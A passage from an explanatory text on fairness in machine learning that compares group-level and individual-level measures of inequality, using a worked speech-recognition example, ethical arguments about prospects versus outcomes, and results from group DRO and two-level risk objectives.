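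They also prove a general result about models that meet a given accuracy requirement, comparing the model with the least total inequality to the one with the least between-group inequality. If the two differ in between-group inequality, the second must have more inequality within groups and more in total. If the second model's total were no higher, it would also have the least total inequality, but with a smaller gap between groups, which contradicts the choice of the first. The result compares only these two models, so it doesn't imply that every reduction in a group gap increases inequality within groups.

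### The experiments on reoffending

Speicher and colleagues tested this on COMPAS data, with 5,786 defendants and five features. The desirable label predicts that a defendant will not reoffend within two years. They varied the threshold at which a logistic regression model gives that label, and compared groups defined by combinations of gender and race. Total inequality reached nearly 0.6, while between-group inequality never rose above about 0.01.

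They then trained models with an existing method that limits the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. Here, a false negative is a defendant the model wrongly expects to reoffend. As they tightened the limit, inequality between the groups fell, but inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Total inequality rose as the limit went from 0.8 to 0.6 of its unconstrained value, and at some settings it was higher than with no limit.

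The rise in total inequality is evidence that a group constraint can shift errors around inside a group. The small share of between-group inequality is easier to misread. Suppose a classifier has error rates of 10% and 30% on two groups of equal size. If each error counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, the variance is 0.16, and the difference between groups accounts for 0.01 of it, or about 6%. A threefold gap in error rates can therefore look negligible beside the total, because each individual outcome is either 0 or 1, while the group means fall in between. Speicher and colleagues accept that a developer may have reason to focus on the gap between groups, either to meet legal requirements or to redress a history of prejudice.

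A developer also can't safely minimize the index alone, because it measures only how benefits differ between people. Suppose one in ten applicants deserves a loan, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Refusing everybody is right 90% of the time and gives an index of 0.056. Lending to everybody lowers the index to 0.012, because most people then get the same undeserved benefit, but it is right only 10% of the time. This is why the theorem includes an accuracy requirement.

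### The same split for models E and G

The index equals the variance divided by twice the squared mean, so the variance splits in the same way. Models E and G are easy to compare because both have a mean loss of 2.5. The table also splits the within-group part into differences between users and differences between one user's requests.

| Source of variance | Model E | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two groups | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
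| Between users in the same group | 0.7875 | 1.9875 |
| Between requests by the same user | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Total | 2.25 | 3.65 |

Moving from E to G cuts between-group variance by 0.5 and raises within-group variance by 1.9, from 1.6875 to 3.5875. Of that rise, 0.7 comes from larger differences between a user's own requests, which someone defending the individual user may be willing to overlook. The other 1.2 comes from larger differences between users. Ana alone accounts for more than half of the between-user variance under G.

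Variance is a poor training objective for the same reason the entropy index is, but it shows where inequality shifted when group DRO selected G.

### A group average as each member's prospect

A defender of using the group as the unit can answer that the average is fair to each member if it matches the loss each could expect. Before anyone has made a request, nobody knows whose request will fail. If failures occur by chance, the group's risk is every member's expected loss, and a model that lowers that risk improves every member's prospects.

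This works when errors fall by chance. If each of the sixteen majority losses under model G were equally likely to fall on any request from any majority user, every user in the group would have an expected loss of 2.625. Their average losses would also even out over time, typically differing from 2.625 by about 0.15 after 200 requests each.

The recognizer fails Ana because of how she speaks, not by chance, so if this continues, her expected loss is 6 on every request. If the other patterns also continue, four other majority users can expect an average loss of 3, and three can expect 1. The majority's average doesn't match the expected loss of any of its eight members. The minority's average does match its members' expected loss, because all four of their requests have a loss of 2.

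Ana never had a chance of being understood, because her voice was settled before she signed up. The defender might say that the developers didn't know before launch who would be in her position, but their ignorance didn't give her a chance, and a single recording might have revealed the problem.

If users make repeated requests, developers can test whether errors fall on users by chance. They can randomly split each user's requests into two halves, find the users with the highest average loss in the first half, and check those users' average loss in the second. If errors fall by chance, the second-half average will drop back to the group's average. If it stays high, the group contains people whose bad results were predictable, which the group average doesn't show.

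### Prospects or final outcomes

Moral philosophers and economists disagree about whether to judge a policy by the prospects it gives people or by how people end up. Harsanyi's impartial observer ranks societies by average expected welfare. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected with a case where two people have an equal claim to one indivisible benefit. On Harsanyi's theory, giving it to the first person is as good as tossing a coin for it. Diamond preferred the coin toss because it gives the second person a chance.

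A recognizer that always fails Ana has the same group risk as one that fails a randomly chosen majority user equally often and equally badly, yet Diamond's argument counts against the first. A defender of Harsanyi could reply that birth was already a lottery, in which anyone might have had Ana's voice. But the two people in Diamond's case were born by the same lottery, and few people would accept that as a reason to skip the coin toss between them.

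The philosopher Johann Frick made a similar distinction in a 2015 article on risk. He compared a vaccine that fully protects nearly all children but leaves a small fraction to die with one that saves every child but leaves each with a disability. Frick argued that if every child faces the same small risk of dying, we can justify the first vaccine to each of them, because each has a good prospect from it. If doctors know beforehand which children it will fail, we can't justify it to those children in this way. Ana is closer to these known victims, though being misheard is a far smaller harm than death.

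Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued in 2013 that good prospects for everyone don't always justify a gamble. Even when everyone faces the same gamble, we may know for certain that somebody will end up badly off without knowing who. If we would reject the gamble on learning who that person was, whoever it turned out to be, then we should reject it now. On this view, both chance errors and predictable errors can be objectionable, and a group average is a poor guide to either.

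The dispute matters less when people use a system often. If someone makes hundreds of speech requests with independent chance errors, their average outcome will be close to the expected outcome, so both views give nearly the same answer. But a patient who receives only one dose recommendation can get a fatal dose even when the expected outcome was good. A group average is therefore easiest to defend when errors are unpredictable, use is frequent and no single failure does much harm.

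### The same dispute in public health

Public-health researchers argued over the same choice of unit around 2000. In a 1999 article in the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*, Christopher Murray, Emmanuela Gakidou and Julio Frenk proposed measuring health inequality across individuals, much as economists measure income inequality. They objected that averages for social groups hide large differences among members, and that the size of a gap depends on which groups the researcher picks. Social categories also differ from country to country, which makes international comparison difficult.

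Paula Braveman, Nancy Krieger and John Lynch replied in the same journal the following year. They objected that a measure across individuals doesn't show whether the people in poor health are also poor, or belong to a group that faces discrimination. It therefore leaves out the inequalities that raise the most serious questions of justice. Young defended group comparisons of income on similar grounds.

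For Model G, comparing dialects gives risks of 2.625 and 2, which hides Ana's loss of 6. A measure across individuals reflects her loss, but it would not change if different people belonged to the minority. Suppose Ana and one of the users with an average loss of 3 were the minority, and the two actual minority users were in the majority. The variance across users would still be 2.05, but the minority's risk would be 4.5 and the majority's would be 2.

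Chance also complicated the individual measure. In a follow-up article from 2000, Gakidou, Murray and Frenk preferred a person's expected years of healthy life to the years the person actually lives, because the expectation excludes differences due only to luck. But nobody can observe an individual's life expectancy, since each person dies once. Researchers have to estimate it from other people with similar characteristics, which brings some grouping back in. A speech recognizer's developers are better placed to estimate one user's expected loss, because the same user comes back with new requests.

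### Pessimism inside groups and across them

An objective can protect the worse-served group and the worse-served people in each group at the same time. It applies one risk measure to the losses inside each group and another to the results:

objective = R_across(s₁, …, sₖ), where sⱼ = R_within(the losses in group j).

Group DRO averages the losses within each group (R_within) and takes the maximum across groups (R_across). Replacing the average with CVaR adds a second adversary that shifts weight toward the highest losses inside each group.

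Dentcheva and Tian (2025), in *Robust and Fair Multi-Class Classification via Systemic Risk*, developed a two-level objective of this kind for sorting examples into several classes. One of the measures they use is the mean plus a penalty, κ times the average amount by which losses exceed the mean, where losses below the mean count as zero excess. The setting κ lies between 0 and 1. For two groups with shares π₁ and π₂ of the data, using this measure across groups gives

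π₁s₁ + π₂s₂ + κ·π₁π₂·|s₁ − s₂|.

The last term penalizes the gap between the groups.

With κ = 1 across groups and plain averages inside them, model E scores 2.5 + 0.16 × (4 − 2.125) = 2.8, and model G scores 2.5 + 0.16 × (2.625 − 2) = 2.6. G is better under this objective, as it is under group DRO. If κ = 1 inside the groups as well, the minority's scores remain 4 under E and 2 under G, because its members all have the same loss. The majority's score rises to 2.83 under E and to 3.64 under G, where Ana's losses are far above the mean. The totals become 3.25 for E and 3.575 for G, so E is now better.

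The preference changes when κ inside the groups reaches about 0.38, so a small amount of pessimism inside groups may leave the choice unchanged.

An objective that takes CVaR inside each group and then the maximum across groups behaves in the same way. Of the four models, G has the lowest score when the CVaR level is above about 0.81, U when it is between 0.5 and 0.81, and E when it is below 0.5. These figures treat each request as a separate unit. If the objective first averages each user's losses and then takes CVaR over the users in each group at a level of 0.25, U scores 3.5, E scores 4 and G scores 4.5. So a developer who takes the maximum across groups still has to choose whether the units inside each group are requests or users.

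### Tests of the two-level objectives

Dentcheva and Tian (2025) tested the penalized measure on mislabelled pictures of handwritten digits. They moved 10% of each digit's training examples into other classes, then compared a classifier that used the penalized measure within each class with one that used plain averages. Over 100 runs, the penalized version had a higher F1 score, which combines how many members of a class the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that class. Smaller penalties worked better than larger ones, although a κ of 0.01 made no significant difference. These results are somewhat reassuring, given how much mislabelled examples damaged example-level CVaR. However, the penalty is milder than CVaR with a small tail, and the test used a plain average across classes, so it examined the penalty only within classes.

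*Fairness in Multi-Class Multi-Group Classification Problems via Contextual Coherent Risk Measures* (Dentcheva and Tian, 2026) adds a third level. For each possible correct answer, the objective measures the risk of each social group and combines these risks across groups. It then combines the results across answers. Dentcheva and Tian tested the method on the Adult data, drawing 20,000 records in each of 100 runs. They compared groups by the true positive rate, the share of high earners whom the model correctly identifies, and divided the lowest group's rate by the highest. With race as the attribute, this ratio was 0.74 for an ordinary linear classifier and 0.88 for the new method. The new method's ratio was still 0.87 when they gave a fifth of the training examples the wrong race label.

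Wrong labels lowered the ratios of two competing methods more than the new method's. With sex as the attribute, flipping a fifth of the labels lowered their ratios from 0.93 to 0.90 and from 0.94 to 0.90, while the new method's fell from 0.953 to 0.946. A third competing method did as well as the new method on sex, but not on race.

These results concern gaps between groups, so they don't show that the objective protects people like Ana. The settings also make that protection doubtful, because Dentcheva and Tian used κ = 1 across groups but only 0.1 within them. With those values in the speech example, E scores 2.85 and G scores 2.70, and the objective still selects the model that treats Ana worst. Testing protection within groups would require raising the inner setting and reporting the losses of each group's worst-served members.

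### Two levels in the allocation of resources

A two-level objective can also give a person more or less weight depending on the size of their group. In *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning*, Wang and Chen (2026) train models whose predictions guide the allocation of a limited resource. In decision-focused learning, the training objective includes the quality of the decisions that the predictions lead to, either alongside accuracy or in place of it. For medical care, that quality depends on how much each patient benefits.

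An individual measure of welfare adds up a function of each person's benefit u:

welfare = Σ uᵢ^(1−t)/(1−t)

At t = 0 the formula gives the total benefit. As t grows, the worst-off person counts for more, and in the limit only that person counts. (At t = 1 the formula uses logarithms.) The group version applies the formula within each group, converts the result to a positive score where necessary, and then applies the formula to the groups' scores.

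Wang and Chen point out that the two versions coincide at t = 1 and t = 2, where group membership makes no difference to the allocation. At other values the group's size matters, because each score comes from a sum over members instead of an average. Their medical data contain 5,582 Black patients and 43,202 others. If every patient had the same cost and the same benefit from each unit of care, the group version would give each Black patient about 3.9 times as much care as each non-Black patient at t = 0.5, and 2.3 times as much at t = 1.5. At t = 3 it would give each non-Black patient about 1.5 times as much as each Black patient. A developer might have reasons to favour a smaller group, but greater concern for the worst off doesn't explain why the preference should reverse at t = 3.

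The main experiments can't show whether the individual or the group version works better, because they use t = 2, where the versions are identical, and because every method in the comparison allocates care by the same measure. In these experiments, training the largest neural network on decision quality alone produced a disparity of 71.0 between the two groups' prediction errors. Adding that disparity to the objective lowered it to 27.2 without making the decisions worse. Adding average accuracy instead lowered it almost as much, to 27.3, even though average accuracy doesn't target the disparity directly.

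### What pessimism at both levels costs

CVaR for a small group depends on very few people, such as ten in a group of 100 at a level of 0.1. In *Quantile Risk Control*, Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022) show how to calculate an upper bound on CVaR from a validation sample, at a chosen level of confidence and without assuming a shape for the loss distribution. They find the worst distribution that is plausible given the sample and calculate its CVaR. They also suggest equalizing such a measure across groups.

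The simplest limit of this kind moves a share √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) of the sample to the highest possible loss, where n is the number of examples and 1 − δ is the confidence. For 100 people and 95% confidence, this share is 12%, which covers the whole of a 10% tail, so the limit on CVaR is the highest possible loss. The developer needs about 150 people in the group before the limit falls below that. With losses between 0 and 1, 100 people are enough to limit the group's average loss to 0.12 above its measured value. Snell and colleagues use sharper methods for the tail, but a 10% tail of 100 people contains only ten people, who provide little information whichever method is used.

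Two-level training needs the same group labels as group DRO. If the lower level compares users, it also needs a record of who made each request. The developer then holds both a person's group and their history of use, which makes a leak more harmful and may be harder to justify under the EU's rules on sensitive data.

Pessimism within groups also brings back the problem of garbled recordings and wrong transcripts, which can fill a group's high-loss tail as easily as the whole data set's.

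The drop in average performance varies. In the speech example, moving from G to E leaves the average loss unchanged, and moving from G to U raises it from 2.5 to 2.6. In their second experiment, Dentcheva and Tian trained models on Californian data to predict who has public health insurance, and tested them in eight states. With race as the attribute, the ratio of true positive rates averaged 0.82 for their method and 0.75 for the ordinary classifier. Average F1 scores across the states were almost equal, at 0.669 and 0.670, but the two methods' scores differed widely in some states. Their method scored higher in five states, including California (0.651 against 0.627), and lower in Texas (0.639 against 0.675), Florida and Georgia.
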